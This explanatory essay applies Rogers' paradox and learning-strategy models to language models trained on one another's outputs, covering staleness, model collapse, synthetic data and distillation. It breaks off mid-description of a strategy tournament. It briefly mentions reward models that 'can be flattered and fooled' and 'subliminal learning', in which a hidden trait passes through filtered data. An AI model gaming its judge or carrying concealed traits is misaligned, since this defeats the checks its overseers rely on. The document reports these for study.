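# Imitation and exploration in populations of AI models trained on each other's outputs

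## Copying, finding out, and how language models are trained

A language model is a computer program that predicts text, and nearly all of its knowledge comes from existing text. People wrote almost all of the text used to train early models. Today developers also train models on other models' output, and people publish a good deal of writing based on chatbots' answers. Models and the people who write with them now resemble groups that anthropologists and biologists have studied for decades, whose members learn mostly from each other and only occasionally from the world. Researchers call this social learning, and they study when copying helps such a group and when it leaves everyone repeating something that is no longer true.

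Pope Francis died on 21 April 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him. At the end of May, journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle and the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked chatbots who the pope was. ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini all named Francis, and Copilot also gave the date of his death. These answers appear in the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study in which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 chatbot answers about the news. They found significant accuracy problems in a fifth of the answers, and outdated information was among the most common faults.

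Suppose ten people that week each need the pope's name for something they will publish. One checks the Vatican's announcement and writes "Leo". The other nine ask a chatbot and copy its answer, "Francis", the name of the pope who has died. A developer then adds all ten pages to the training text of the next chatbot, and nothing in them shows which author checked the announcement. A model that reproduces the proportions in its training text will answer "Leo" one time in ten.

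This would not really happen with the papacy, because thousands of reporters covered the succession and their pages would far outnumber the nine. Far fewer reporters cover a change in the rules on asylum support. That was one of the topics in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a later test in which the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Some answers still presented old information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Asking a chatbot is also common now. About half of American adults use one, and about 42% of those users search for information with it, according to a Pew Research Center survey that McQue (2026) cites in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*.

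### Copying, finding out and tracking the truth

Copying, or social learning, means acquiring a belief or behaviour from another learner's output without testing it against the world. Finding out, also called individual learning or exploration, means getting information from the world by trial, observation, experiment or proof, which takes time and effort. In *Machine Culture* (2023), Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues also count learning from another individual's products as social learning, so the term covers learning from a web page.

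By these definitions, a lot of what people call research is copying. Someone who reads in a newspaper that Leo is pope has copied, while the reporter who stood in St Peter's Square and heard the name has found out. Checking the Vatican's own announcement is close enough to count as finding out. Copying takes little effort because someone earlier in the chain has already done the work of finding out.

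Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, draw much the same distinction, between transmission and truth-seeking, and illustrate it with an experiment. Four-year-olds tried blocks on a toy machine until they worked out which ones made it light up. Language models were given a written account of what the children had tried and what had happened. The models of that time did badly, which is little evidence about current ones, but even a more skilled model given the same account could not have chosen which block to try next, as the children could. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik add that imitation alone would be useless if nobody in the group could innovate.

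A population tracks the truth when most of its members hold the currently correct belief and continue to do so as the facts change. High accuracy on a single date is not enough, because a population that memorised a perfect encyclopedia and learned nothing afterwards would become a little less accurate every year.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) distinguishes two ways a copy can fail. A lossy copy is a worse version of something still true. An outdated copy may match its source perfectly, but the facts have since changed. The EBU study contains examples of both. Gemini cited a White House text about tariffs that punished Canada and Mexico over fentanyl trafficking, but described them as tariffs on "fentanyl-related items". Copilot reported that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", based on a BBC article from 2006.

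Copying fidelity, σ, is the probability that a piece of knowledge survives one round of copying. The rate of change, u, is the probability that a given fact changes from one generation to the next. If no model finds out anything new, the share of facts that the population holds and that are still true is multiplied by σ(1 − u) each round. With σ = 0.9 and u = 0.05, about a fifth of the original share is left after ten rounds.

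### A model as a probability distribution

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the product of these gives the probability of a whole text:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

The software produces text by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the end of the text, and repeating. This process is called sampling, and its randomness is why the same question can get different answers.

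A setting called temperature, τ, controls how far the draw favours likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by τ before turning them into probabilities. Suppose that after "The current pope is" a model gives 70% to Francis, 20% to Leo and 10% to Benedict:

| Temperature | Francis | Leo | Benedict | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 1.16 |
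| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 1.47 |

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. It is the average of −log₂ p over the possible outcomes, so it is zero if the model always gives the same answer and 1.58 bits if three answers are equally likely. At low temperature the correct answer nearly disappears here, only because it was less common. Xie and Hu (2026) point out in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that when the output becomes training text, low-temperature sampling removes rare content before the next model is trained on it.

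That rare content is the tail of the distribution, the very large number of outputs that each have a small probability. It includes uncommon words and facts that few people have written down. In one of his experiments, Le trained a small model on text about 2,000 fictional people, some of whom came up far more often than others. The model had learnt the tail badly even before any copying between models. It gave the right home city for only 31% of the thousand people mentioned about once each, compared with 99% of the 200 mentioned most.

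Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. To calculate it, one averages the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens that actually came next, reverses the sign and exponentiates. Le measured a perplexity of 47 for a small model on Wikipedia text, meaning the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it had 47 equally likely tokens to choose from. Entropy describes the model's own output, so a model can have low entropy because it produces nearly the same thing every time, yet have high perplexity because it gives very low probability to what people actually write.

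### Where each stage of training gets its information

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of a model's knowledge. Over weeks or months the training software runs through billions or trillions of examples, by the account in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights. The objective, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes it, is to maximise the average over the corpus of

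Σₜ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

so the token that really came next should get as high a probability as possible. Every term compares the model with the text, and none compares it with the world. A page from June 2025 that names Francis counts exactly as much as a page that names Leo. Pretraining is therefore copying, and the resulting "base model" reproduces the patterns in its data indiscriminately, misinformation included, as *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains. Knowledge of the world does get in, but second-hand, through writers who looked or who copied from someone who did. A survey of the field, *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024), suggests that "emulation" may be a better word than imitation. Psychologists use it for learners that reproduce a result without the method behind it, and a model in pretraining gets the finished sentence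 without the afternoon in the archive.

Supervised fine-tuning is also a form of copying. It trains the model to follow instructions, using the same kind of objective on a much smaller set of example answers. People write these examples or, increasingly, generate them with other models.

Preference tuning trains a model toward outputs that judges prefer. In the usual version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs or lists of answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the whole procedure as inferring a hidden reward from noisy preferences that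 may differ from judge to judge.

Whether this counts as finding out depends on the question. The model does learn by trial what judges like. On factual questions, such as those about popes or vaccines, it learns only the judges' opinion, which is as reliable as the checking they did. The judge may itself be a model of human taste, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, warns that such models "can be flattered and fooled".

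Reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable answer lets a model find things out rather than copy them, though only within a narrow range of tasks. The model produces attempts, a verifier (a procedure that accepts or rejects an output by a test of correctness) scores them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. *Controllable AI* (2026) states the goal as maximising the expected reward over the model's own outputs. A program that fails its unit tests receives no reward, however much it resembles good code. Somebody has to pay for the computing time and for writing the tests. The distinction between copying and finding out is less clear when the verifier is an answer key. Unlike a proof checker, which examines the proof itself, a key can only confirm that the model agrees with whoever compiled it, and a wrong key will teach a wrong answer.

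How much new knowledge enters at this stage is disputed. *What Broke & Why* calls reinforcement learning "a sculptor, not a source", meaning that the knowledge comes from pretraining. The game of Go is evidence against this as a general rule. Brinkmann and colleagues describe how AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games, played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and developed strategies beyond those of human players. Unlike most questions, however, Go has exact rules and a definite winner.

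Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. This helps them stay current without new training, but it is another form of copying, and the 2006 article on bird flu shows how it can go wrong.

### Fresh data, synthetic data and the routes between models

Synthetic data is training data that a model generated. A lineage is a sequence of models in which each learns partly or wholly from the output of the one before. Fresh data comes from outside the lineage, usually from people writing about the world, and the fresh fraction, f, is its share of a generation's training data. Researchers build lineages to study model collapse, the loss of accuracy or variety over generations of training on model output. Typically, as in Le's procedure, they sample text from one generation at temperature 1, mix it with fresh text in the proportion f, train the next generation on the mixture, and repeat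 about ten times.

Outside the laboratory, f is hard to know because text typed by a person isn't necessarily fresh. The nine people who asked a chatbot about the pope wrote their own pages, but they repeated the chatbot's answer. Le accounts for this with the formula f = (1 − s)h, where s is the share of the corpus that models write directly and h is the share of human writers who found out for themselves. If s = 0.3 and h = 0.2, people typed 70% of the corpus, but only 14% of the whole corpus is fresh.

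Scraped web text is the route that nobody controls. Users post model output, or retell it in their own words, and a developer's crawler collects the pages months later. The developer does not know which pages came from a model, which model it was, or whether anyone checked them. A detector of machine-written text might catch some pasted output, but an answer retold by a person contains little for it to detect.

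Developers also generate synthetic data deliberately, for instance to replace expensive human examples in fine-tuning. They know where this data came from, can choose the prompts and sampling temperature, and can discard any output that fails a test.

Distillation has a narrower purpose. A developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a particular, usually stronger "teacher" so that the student behaves like it. This can take very little data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions capable models that researchers fine-tuned on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model. The same report notes that distillation cannot directly advance the state of the art, since a teacher has to exist already. Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended. Xie and Hu describe experiments on "subliminal learning" in which a teacher with an induced preference for owls generated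 data unrelated to owls, and the student acquired the preference even after the researchers had filtered the data. So even a careful reading of synthetic data does not always reveal what a model will learn from it. The effect did not appear when teacher and student came from different starting models.

### Where the analogy with social learning is loose

Social learning theory deals with creatures that have strategies. In a model the anthropologist Alan Rogers published in 1988, some individuals copy others and some find things out for themselves, and whichever strategy does better becomes more common. The model led to Rogers' paradox, in which copying, because it takes less effort than finding out, can spread through a population until its members do no better on average than if nobody copied. With language models, people make the choice between copying and finding out, rather than the models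 themselves. Developers make it when they set the mixture of training data and decide whether to pay for verifiers, and users make it when they either ask a chatbot or go and look for themselves. Le's account of the loop also has people making the choice, and drifting toward whichever option benefits them more.

Brinkmann and colleagues observe that a kind of selection acts on models because people choose among them. But people choose for price, speed and a pleasant manner as well as for accuracy, so a lineage of models can succeed commercially while its knowledge becomes outdated.

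Models also copy differently from children. Children imitate selectively. In experiments cited by Yiu and colleagues, they reproduced what an adult meant to do and left out the failed attempts. A model in pretraining learns from the mistakes in its data too, except where a developer has removed them. It also learns from millions of writers at once, whereas a child copies a few people it knows. In *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025) allow for this by adding a simulated AI that learns from all the other agents in Rogers' population, and they stress how simplified that AI is. Developers can also store an old corpus or an old set of weights and start again from it, which no animal population can do.

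Le concedes that the parallel is "not one of mechanism", but argues that some results depend only on rates, costs and channels, and so carry over to anything that has them. That seems right for the arithmetic of loss. It is less certain for Rogers' paradox, which also needs the mix of copiers and learners to respond to the payoffs. In Rogers' model, no individual switches between copying and learning, but selection makes learners more common over the generations whenever learning has the higher payoff. A developer who runs short of fresh data, by contrast, has to hire people to produce it, build a verifier where the subject allows one, or hope that enough people keep looking things up and publishing what they find.

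## Why cheap copying can leave a population no better off

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, imagined an animal called the snerdwump that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps work out for themselves how to behave, and the rest copy a random member of the previous generation. In Rogers' example, a rat that tries whatever it finds will sometimes eat poison, while a rat that eats only what an elder eats avoids most of the poison but misses new foods. Each snerdwump inherits one way of learning for life, and selection favours whichever way leaves more offspring.

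### Where the mix settles

Suppose a model scores 1 if it behaves correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A learner always works out the correct behavior for itself, but doing so lowers its score by c, so it scores 1 − c whatever the others do. A copier avoids this reduction, but it is right only if its source was right and the correct behavior has not changed since.

Let L be the share of learners in the population and p the share of all members who are right. A copier's source was right with probability p, and the answer still holds with probability 1 − u, so the copier is right with probability (1 − u)p. Adding the learners, who are all right, to the copiers who are right gives

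p = L + (1 − L)(1 − u)p

and solving for p gives the level at which accuracy settles if L stays the same:

p = L / (1 − (1 − L)(1 − u))

This is an average over many facts, or over a long time for one fact. It also assumes that p settles much faster than L changes. McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) made the same assumption in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning*, and found in numerical checks that it was very accurate unless selection was very strong.

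Rogers derived this result by tracing each copied behaviour back to the learner who first acquired it. That learner lived τ generations ago with probability L(1 − L)^(τ − 1), and the behaviour is still right with probability (1 − u)^τ. Multiplying the two and summing over every τ gives (1 − u)p again. Copied information is on average 1/L generations old, which is two generations if half the population are learners and a hundred if one in a hundred are.

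So a copier's payoff, (1 − u)p, falls as learners become rarer, while a learner's payoff stays at 1 − c. The first copier in a population of learners earns 1 − u, which beats 1 − c whenever u is smaller than c. Copying then spreads until the two payoffs are equal, (1 − u)p = 1 − c, which happens at

L = (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)c)

Take c = 0.3 and u = 0.05, so that a given fact changes once in 20 generations on average:

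| Learners (L) | Share right (p) | A copier earns | A learner earns | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0.95 (the first one) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 38% | 92% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| 12.3% | 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5% | 51% | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.50 |

The first copiers raise the population's mean earnings, which peak at 0.81 when learners have fallen to about 38% of the population. At that point a copier still earns 0.88 and a learner only 0.70, so copying keeps spreading, and each additional copier now lowers the mean. Copying stops spreading when the learners' share, L, reaches 0.123, where everyone earns 0.70, the same as before the first copier appeared.

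Learners don't disappear altogether, because copiers become less accurate without them. If everyone starts out right and from then on only copies, accuracy after t generations is 0.95^t. After seven generations it is just below 0.70, and a lone learner would do better than the copiers around it. Accuracy falls below one half after 14 generations and below a tenth after 45.

### Why copying spreads although it does not help

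A snerdwump that copies keeps the whole saving of 0.3, while others bear the harm of having one fewer first-hand source in the next generation. Learners, by contrast, do all the work of finding an answer and receive nothing from those who copy it. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009), in *Rogers’ Paradox Recast and Resolved*, compare this to the producers and scroungers that biologists describe in foraging animals, where some individuals find food and others take it.

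The population has the same mean payoff at the equilibrium as when everyone is a learner, but it is right much less often. When everyone is a learner, the population is always right, and learning lowers the mean payoff by 0.30. At the equilibrium, learning lowers it by only 0.037, but the population is right 73.7% of the time. The 0.263 lost in accuracy cancels the 0.263 saved on learning. For a population that is supposed to track the truth, the loss of accuracy matters more than the unchanged payoff.

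### Better copying changes the mix and not the payoff

It would be natural to expect that cheaper or more accurate copying would help. Rogers let copying take away a share s of the benefit, which replaces c with c − s in the denominator of the formula for L. Imperfect fidelity, σ, acts like extra change in the world, so that σ(1 − u) takes the place of 1 − u. Each row below alters one thing from the worked example:

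| Case | Learners (L) | Share right (p) | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free, perfect copying | 12.3% | 74% | 0.70 |
| Copying costs s = 0.1 | 18.4% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Copying fidelity σ = 0.9 | 39.6% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Slower change, u = 0.01 | 2.4% | 71% | 0.70 |
| Cheaper finding out, c = 0.2 | 21.1% | 84% | 0.80 |
| No copying at all | 100% | 100% | 0.70 |

When copying improves, more individuals copy until the benefit is gone. Better copying even makes the population less accurate. With perfect copies, 74% of the population are right, compared with 82% when one copy in ten fails, because unreliable copies give more individuals a reason to find out for themselves. The population is also slightly less accurate in a more stable world, because almost nobody checks the world directly.

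If people respond to payoffs as Rogers' population does, a chatbot that answers faster or makes fewer copying errors will lead fewer people to check facts for themselves, and will not by itself leave the public better informed. That is a strong assumption, because people also look things up out of duty or curiosity, or because an employer pays them to. Still, how faithfully a chatbot repeats its sources is a poor guide to how well informed its users will be in the long run.

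### What happens after a change

Accuracy averages 74% over the long run but swings widely, because a change in the world makes all the copiers wrong at once. McElreath and colleagues calculate that if the world then stays still, the share who are right in the t-th generation after the change is 1 − (1 − L)^t. With L = 0.123, only the learners are right in the first generation. Accuracy passes one half in the sixth and reaches about 93% in the twentieth, roughly when the next change is due.

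Simulations show the same cycle. *The evolution of social learning*, an online programming tutorial, simulates 10,000 individuals for 1,000 generations. Learning on one's own lowers an individual's payoff by 0.2 and works only half the time, and the world changes about every ten generations. Copiers came to make up about 80% of the population. The population's mean payoff was sometimes above a learner's but often below it. Halving this penalty for learning reduced the copiers' share to about half. In a similar exercise from *Rogers’ Paradox*, a chapter of a simulation textbook, the mean payoff in individual runs sometimes fell far below that of an all-learner population, although the average over ten runs matched it.

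### When copying does raise the mean

This seems hard to reconcile with human history. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, point out that people occupy a wider range than any other species and argue that social learning is essential to that. Boyd, in *Culture*, gives the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage. The ice trapped it for two winters and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy, in a region where the Central Inuit have fed their children for at least 700 years. The Inuit had learnt how to live there over centuries and passed that knowledge on, and the crew could hardly have worked it out in two winters.

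In *Why Does Culture Increase Human Adaptability?* (1995), Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson found that Rogers' result holds for a much broader class of models than his own. Copying does not raise mean fitness if its only benefit is sparing copiers the burden of learning for themselves, but it can if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

At an equilibrium where copiers and learners coexist, everyone receives the payoff from learning, so copying helps the population only if it raises that payoff. In the table, only cutting c from 0.3 to 0.2 changes the mean.

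One way copying can make a population better off is by letting individuals be selective about when they work things out for themselves. Becoming Human, an educational website, gives the example of discovering that heating a stone makes it easier to knap, or flake into tools. A few people happen to see something that makes this obvious, but everyone else would find it difficult to work out. If people can copy, those few can make the discovery and the rest can copy them, instead of each person having to make it alone, however hard it is.

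Suppose that finding out lowers the payoff by 0.1 on half of all occasions and by 0.5 on the other half, at random. The average reduction is still 0.3, so a population that never copies has a mean payoff of 0.70. Now let everyone copy when finding out would lower the payoff by 0.5. Copying spreads until its payoff equals that of finding out at the smaller reduction, which is 0.90, and the mean payoff is then 0.90 too. About 47% of decisions still involve finding out, all at the smaller reduction.

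Copying can also make a population better off through accumulation, when people improve the techniques they copy. Improving a good technique takes far less effort than inventing one from nothing. In Rogers' model nobody ever improves a copied behaviour, so its value can only fall.

The same distinction applies to tools for looking things up. A search tool that takes a reader straight to the Vatican's announcement of a new pope makes it easier to find out who was elected. A chatbot that repeats a name makes only copying easier, unless the reader uses the answer as a lead and checks it.

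### The assumptions that carry the result

The result that copying leaves a population no better off depends on a changing world. When *The evolution of social learning* keeps the world constant, copiers take over almost completely and the population's mean payoff rises well above a learner's, because an answer, once found, stays right. This suggests that the result matters little for settled mathematics and much more for prices, laws and office-holders, which change.

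This result also requires copiers to choose their sources at random. Random copying passes on right and wrong answers in whatever proportions it finds them, which is why McElreath and colleagues show it can never entirely replace finding out for oneself. Copiers who can see which sources are doing well, and prefer them, increase the share of right behaviour. In the version of the model where the best behaviour varies from place to place, they outcompete random copiers, provided that visible success is at all related to the behaviour.

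Sources can become more reliable even if copiers don't choose among them. Deffner and McElreath (2020), in *When Does Selection Favor Learning from the Old?*, added age groups to Rogers' model and found that this alone changed nothing. But if correct behaviour helps animals survive, those that reach old age are more often right, and a copier benefits from this sorting whichever adult it picks. In one comparison, copiers made up 98% of the population with this sorting and 38% without it. Long after the environment changed, the sorted population was also more accurate than a population made up only of individual learners could be, though it recovered relatively slowly because so few of its members were learning directly from the environment.

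Copying only from neighbours can leave a population better or worse off than Rogers found. Rendell and colleagues simulated 6,400 individuals on a grid. Pure copying raised mean fitness under some conditions, but under others it spread even while pushing mean fitness below that of a population of learners.

Dropping Rogers' assumption that each individual always copies or always finds out for itself is not enough to make the population better off. In the place-to-place version, McElreath and colleagues show that an individual who switches between the two at random does no better on average than the pure types. Switching helps when it depends on information, as with the critical learner, who copies, checks the copy and finds out only if the copy fails. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* shows that copying also evolves and raises the mean payoff when individuals combine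 it with finding out and can specialise in what they find out for themselves.

The remaining assumption is that finding out takes everyone the same effort on every occasion. The result depends heavily on this, as the stone-heating example shows. The assumption that learners are always right makes no real difference, because McElreath and colleagues also analysed learners who sometimes fail and got the same qualitative results.

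### Whether it is a paradox, and what Rogers wanted from it

Rendell and colleagues say that the result is "not inherently paradoxical", and they are right about the logic. Two payoffs must be equal at equilibrium and one of them is fixed, so the other must end up at the same value. The result is surprising only to those who expected copying to help because it saves effort. Population geneticists had long known that selection can fail to raise average fitness when a type does worse as it becomes more common, and Rogers called this general principle "hardly new". He thought his new contribution was the suggestion that culture had probably evolved under that condition.

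Rogers was addressing the dispute over sociobiology, the attempt to explain human social behaviour by natural selection. Critics held that biology constrains culture too weakly to matter. Some sociobiologists replied that selection would have removed the capacity for culture if culture reduced fitness, so one could predict behaviour from fitness and ignore how people learn from each other. Both sides presented their claims as general truths about culture or evolution, so one consistent counterexample was enough to refute either, even an imaginary one like the snerdwumps. Rogers conceded that the model was "far too simple" to describe human culture realistically.

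The snerdwumps are a counterexample to both sides. Selection favours their copying although it does not raise their fitness, and their behaviour may follow the environment closely or hardly at all, depending on the costs. Rogers measured this closeness as the correlation between behaviour and environment, which at equilibrium is (1 − c)/((1 − u)(1 − s)). When copying is free, this reduces to p in the worked example, about 0.74. He also calculated that for 90% of a population to be copiers while the correlation stayed at 0.9, the environment would have to change only once in 162 generations on average, or nearly 4,700 years for humans.

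He expected some kinds of behaviour to track the environment much better than others. The best choice of food can change so quickly that tradition is a poor guide, so foragers should rely on their own observation. Hunting techniques change slowly and are hard to invent, so people should mostly copy them, and those techniques could match the environment only loosely.

Rogers thought that human culture probably is adaptive, so his model must have left out whatever makes it so. He listed four candidates: fitter individuals may be copied more often, copiers may favour behaviours that work, learners may improve what they copy, and individuals may decide whether to copy or learn for themselves according to how good their information is.

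## Learning strategies that mix copying with finding out

Copiers in Rogers' model keep using whatever they copied, even when it clearly doesn't work. *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) adds critical learners, who check whether what they copied works and, if it doesn't, look for something that does on their own.

### Checking the copy

Let k be what copying and checking together take off the payoff, and q the probability that a copy is right. If finding out never fails, a critical learner always ends up right, and it pays for finding out only when the copy was wrong. It therefore earns

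1 − k − (1 − q)c

When everyone is a critical learner, everyone in the previous generation was right, so a copy fails only if the world has changed since, and q = 1 − u. With u = 0.05 and c = 0.3 as before, and k = 0.05, the mean payoff is 1 − 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.935, compared with 0.70 in Rogers' population.

Averaged over many facts, 5% of critical learners find out the answer for themselves in a given generation, compared with 12.3% of Rogers' population. Yet critical learners are always right, while Rogers' population is right 74% of the time. Rogers' learners put most of their effort into rediscovering answers that others already have, whereas critical learners find out only when an answer has stopped working.

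Critical learners keep their advantage when finding out is unreliable. *Model 18* adds them to the online tutorial's simulation of Rogers' population, in which finding out works only half the time. Critical learners took over almost completely. Their mean payoff dipped after each change but never below a learner's, because a critical learner whose copy fails does what a learner would have done. By the tutorial's formula, a population of only critical learners is right about 91% of the time. They keep right answers and retry wrong ones, so right answers build up. Critical learners therefore do better as they become more common, unlike Rogers' copiers, who do worse.

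Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying, and that a population of critical learners resists invasion by the other strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the world changes very fast, or copying lowers fitness much more than finding out does.

The claim that it always beats pure copying depends on the check being free. Suppose instead that copying is free and the 0.05 is the price of checking. Someone who copies from critical learners and skips the check then earns 0.95, which is more than their 0.935. Such free riders spread until their copies fail often enough to cancel what they save, which happens when q = 1 − k/(1 − c). The worked example then settles as follows:

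| Cost of checking (k) | Share who check | Share right | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.985 |
| 0.03 | 100% | 100% | 0.955 |
| 0.05 | 68% | 98% | 0.929 |
| 0.10 | 32% | 90% | 0.857 |
| 0.15 | 19% | 83% | 0.786 |
| 0.21 | 12% | 74% | 0.70 |

When a check costs 0.05, the free riders do little damage. At 0.21, the population returns to Rogers' result, with the same accuracy and payoff as it would have without checking. Lowering the cost of checks raises the mean payoff throughout the table, even with free riders, whereas lowering the cost of copying did not raise it in Rogers' population.

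Learners also have to be able to check what they copy at the time they make the decision. In *Cognitive culture*, a review of research on social learning, Rendell, Fogarty and colleagues give the example of a farmer whose neighbours all plant potatoes. The farmer won't know for months whether another crop would have done better, so copying and then checking is of little use when planting.

### Finding out first

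The conditional learner works in the opposite order, trying to find out first and copying only if that fails. If finding out never fails, it never copies and earns 0.70 like any other learner, so the strategy can only help when finding out sometimes fails.

Suppose finding out works half the time and still lowers the payoff by 0.3, while each copy lowers it by 0.05. The average payoff is then 0.20 in a population of learners, 0.63 in one of conditional learners, and 0.87 in one of critical learners. Conditional learners do better than learners because copying gives them a second chance at an answer that someone else may have found.

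The two strategies are equally accurate here, since each goes wrong only when both the copy and the attempt to find out fail. The difference is in what they pay. A critical learner always pays for a copy and sometimes for finding out, and a conditional learner always pays for finding out and sometimes for a copy. If r is the probability that finding out works, critical learning is better whenever

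c × q > k × r

which is 0.27 against 0.025 in the example. Conditional learning wins when copies are rarely right or very expensive. In the example, copying would have to cost about 1.8 times as much as finding out. Rendell and colleagues saw conditional learning win more often in their simulations on a grid when they let the best behaviour differ from place to place, so that a neighbour's behaviour was often wrong for the individual copying it. The advantage there typically passed to critical learning once finding out cost roughly ten times as much as copying.

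Conditional learning also does better when a nearly right answer has some value. A critical learner rejects a near miss and may find something much worse on its own, whereas a conditional learner whose own attempt fails accepts the near miss. In some simulations, pure random copying beat both strategies when finding out carried a large penalty and was unreliable, and there were only ten possible behaviours, so that a copied behaviour was usually tolerable. Rendell and colleagues suggest pottery decoration and rug weaving as human examples, because pleasing patterns are hard to invent but most patterns in circulation have already pleased someone.

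### Specialising and improving

Individuals in real populations have more to find out than they have time for. *Resolving Rogers' Paradox with Specialized Hybrid Learners* adds this constraint to Rogers' model by making the environment more complex and limiting cognitive resources. A made-up example shows why copying then raises the average payoff. Suppose there are ten questions and each individual can find out the answer to only one. Without copying, everyone gets one answer in ten, and the average payoff per question is 0.07. If individuals instead spread themselves evenly over the questions and copy the other nine answers, then with u = 0.05, about 69% of answers are right and the average payoff per question is 0.66.

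Free riding in this case earns less than finding out: an individual who gives up its speciality and copies that answer too earns about 0.655 on it, compared with 0.70 for finding out. Because each individual can investigate only a limited amount, sources stay scarce enough for finding out to remain worthwhile. If individuals could investigate much more, free riding would become attractive again.

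In *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, Ehn and Laland (2012) let a solution have any number of levels, each worth one more unit of payoff. An axe, for example, starts as a rock and gets better as someone sharpens it, drills a hole in it and adds a handle. Each step also makes the axe harder to copy in full, and an error in copying leaves the copier with a simpler version. Rogers' paradox still held, even though solutions could in principle improve forever. Pure copiers did well while they were rare, but as they approached the whole population, what they could copy dwindled to nothing.

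A critical learner needs a standard for when a copy is good enough to leave alone, but here it is unclear what that standard should be. When every further level is worth the same and is equally hard to reach, trying for another is always worthwhile, so selection raises the standard without limit and the check becomes pointless. Ehn and Laland therefore propose the "individual refiner", which copies first and then always tries to improve on the copy. Conditional learners fared better and still outperformed pure learners, provided that the benefits of copying outweighed its drawbacks. These results assume that each improvement is worth as much as the last, which Ehn and Laland consider less realistic than diminishing returns. With diminishing returns, an individual has a reason to stop and check whether another attempt is worthwhile.

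### Who is nearby, and who has survived

In Rogers' model, copiers can copy anyone and offspring can replace anyone. In Rendell and colleagues' grid model, each copier copied one of its eight neighbours, and each individual's offspring replaced a neighbour. Copiers beside a learner got up-to-date behaviour without the fitness penalty of learning, so they outbred the learner and spread into the learners' territory. Farther back, copiers had only each other to copy. They did badly after every change, but no learner lived close enough to replace them. If a mutation produced a learner among them, its neighbours copied it, did better than it did, and replaced it with their offspring.

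In this way copying spread through almost the whole grid and pushed the mean payoff far below a learner's, sometimes nearly to zero. When Rendell and colleagues made survival depend on payoff, the population shrank, and under strong selection it died out. The damage came mainly from offspring staying near their parents. When individuals copied only from neighbours but offspring could settle anywhere, the results were the same as in a well-mixed population.

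In the cases where pure copying raised the mean payoff, the environment had only ten possible states, near misses earned some payoff, and finding out reduced an individual's payoff by about 0.5 or more. Offspring also started life with their parents' behaviour, which gave copiers an unusual source of information. Successful parents had more offspring, so the neighbourhood filled up with behaviour that had recently worked. When Rendell and colleagues gave offspring random behaviour at birth, the gain disappeared. Critical learners, by contrast, raised the mean payoff in a uniform environment whether individuals copied and settled nearby or anywhere.

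Age groups alone do not resolve the paradox, but age can do similar sorting when wrong behaviour shortens lives. Deffner and McElreath worked out when this leaves the old better informed than the young. In a population of roughly constant size, older adults are more often right as long as the share of young individuals who learn correctly is below

1 − u/(1 − s₀/s₁)

where s₀ and s₁ are the chances of surviving a period with the wrong and the right behaviour. If these are 85% and 93% and u is 0.01, the old are more often right unless more than 88% of the young learn correctly. At u = 0.05 that threshold falls to 42%, because age then mostly means having learnt something a long time ago. So the old make good sources when the world changes slowly and mistakes are deadly. Copiers get the information without paying for it, but others have died to produce it.

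### The social learning strategies tournament

All these models compare a few strategies that the modellers chose. Rendell and colleagues (2010, *Why Copy Others?*) instead offered a €10,000 prize for the best strategy anyone could submit, and received 104 entries. The strategies controlled 100 simulated agents that could each learn up to 100 behaviours. Most behaviours had low payoffs and a few had very high ones, and every payoff had a small chance of changing in each round.

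In each round an agent made one of three moves. With "Innovate", it learned the exact payoff of a randomly chosen behaviour it did not yet know. With "Observe", it saw, with some error, what one or more other agents were doing and what they earned. With "Exploit", it performed a behaviour it already knew, and this was the only move that earned anything. Agents died at random after 50 rounds on average, and those with higher average earnings were more likely to produce the replacements. After a stage of pairwise contests, the ten best strategies all competed together.

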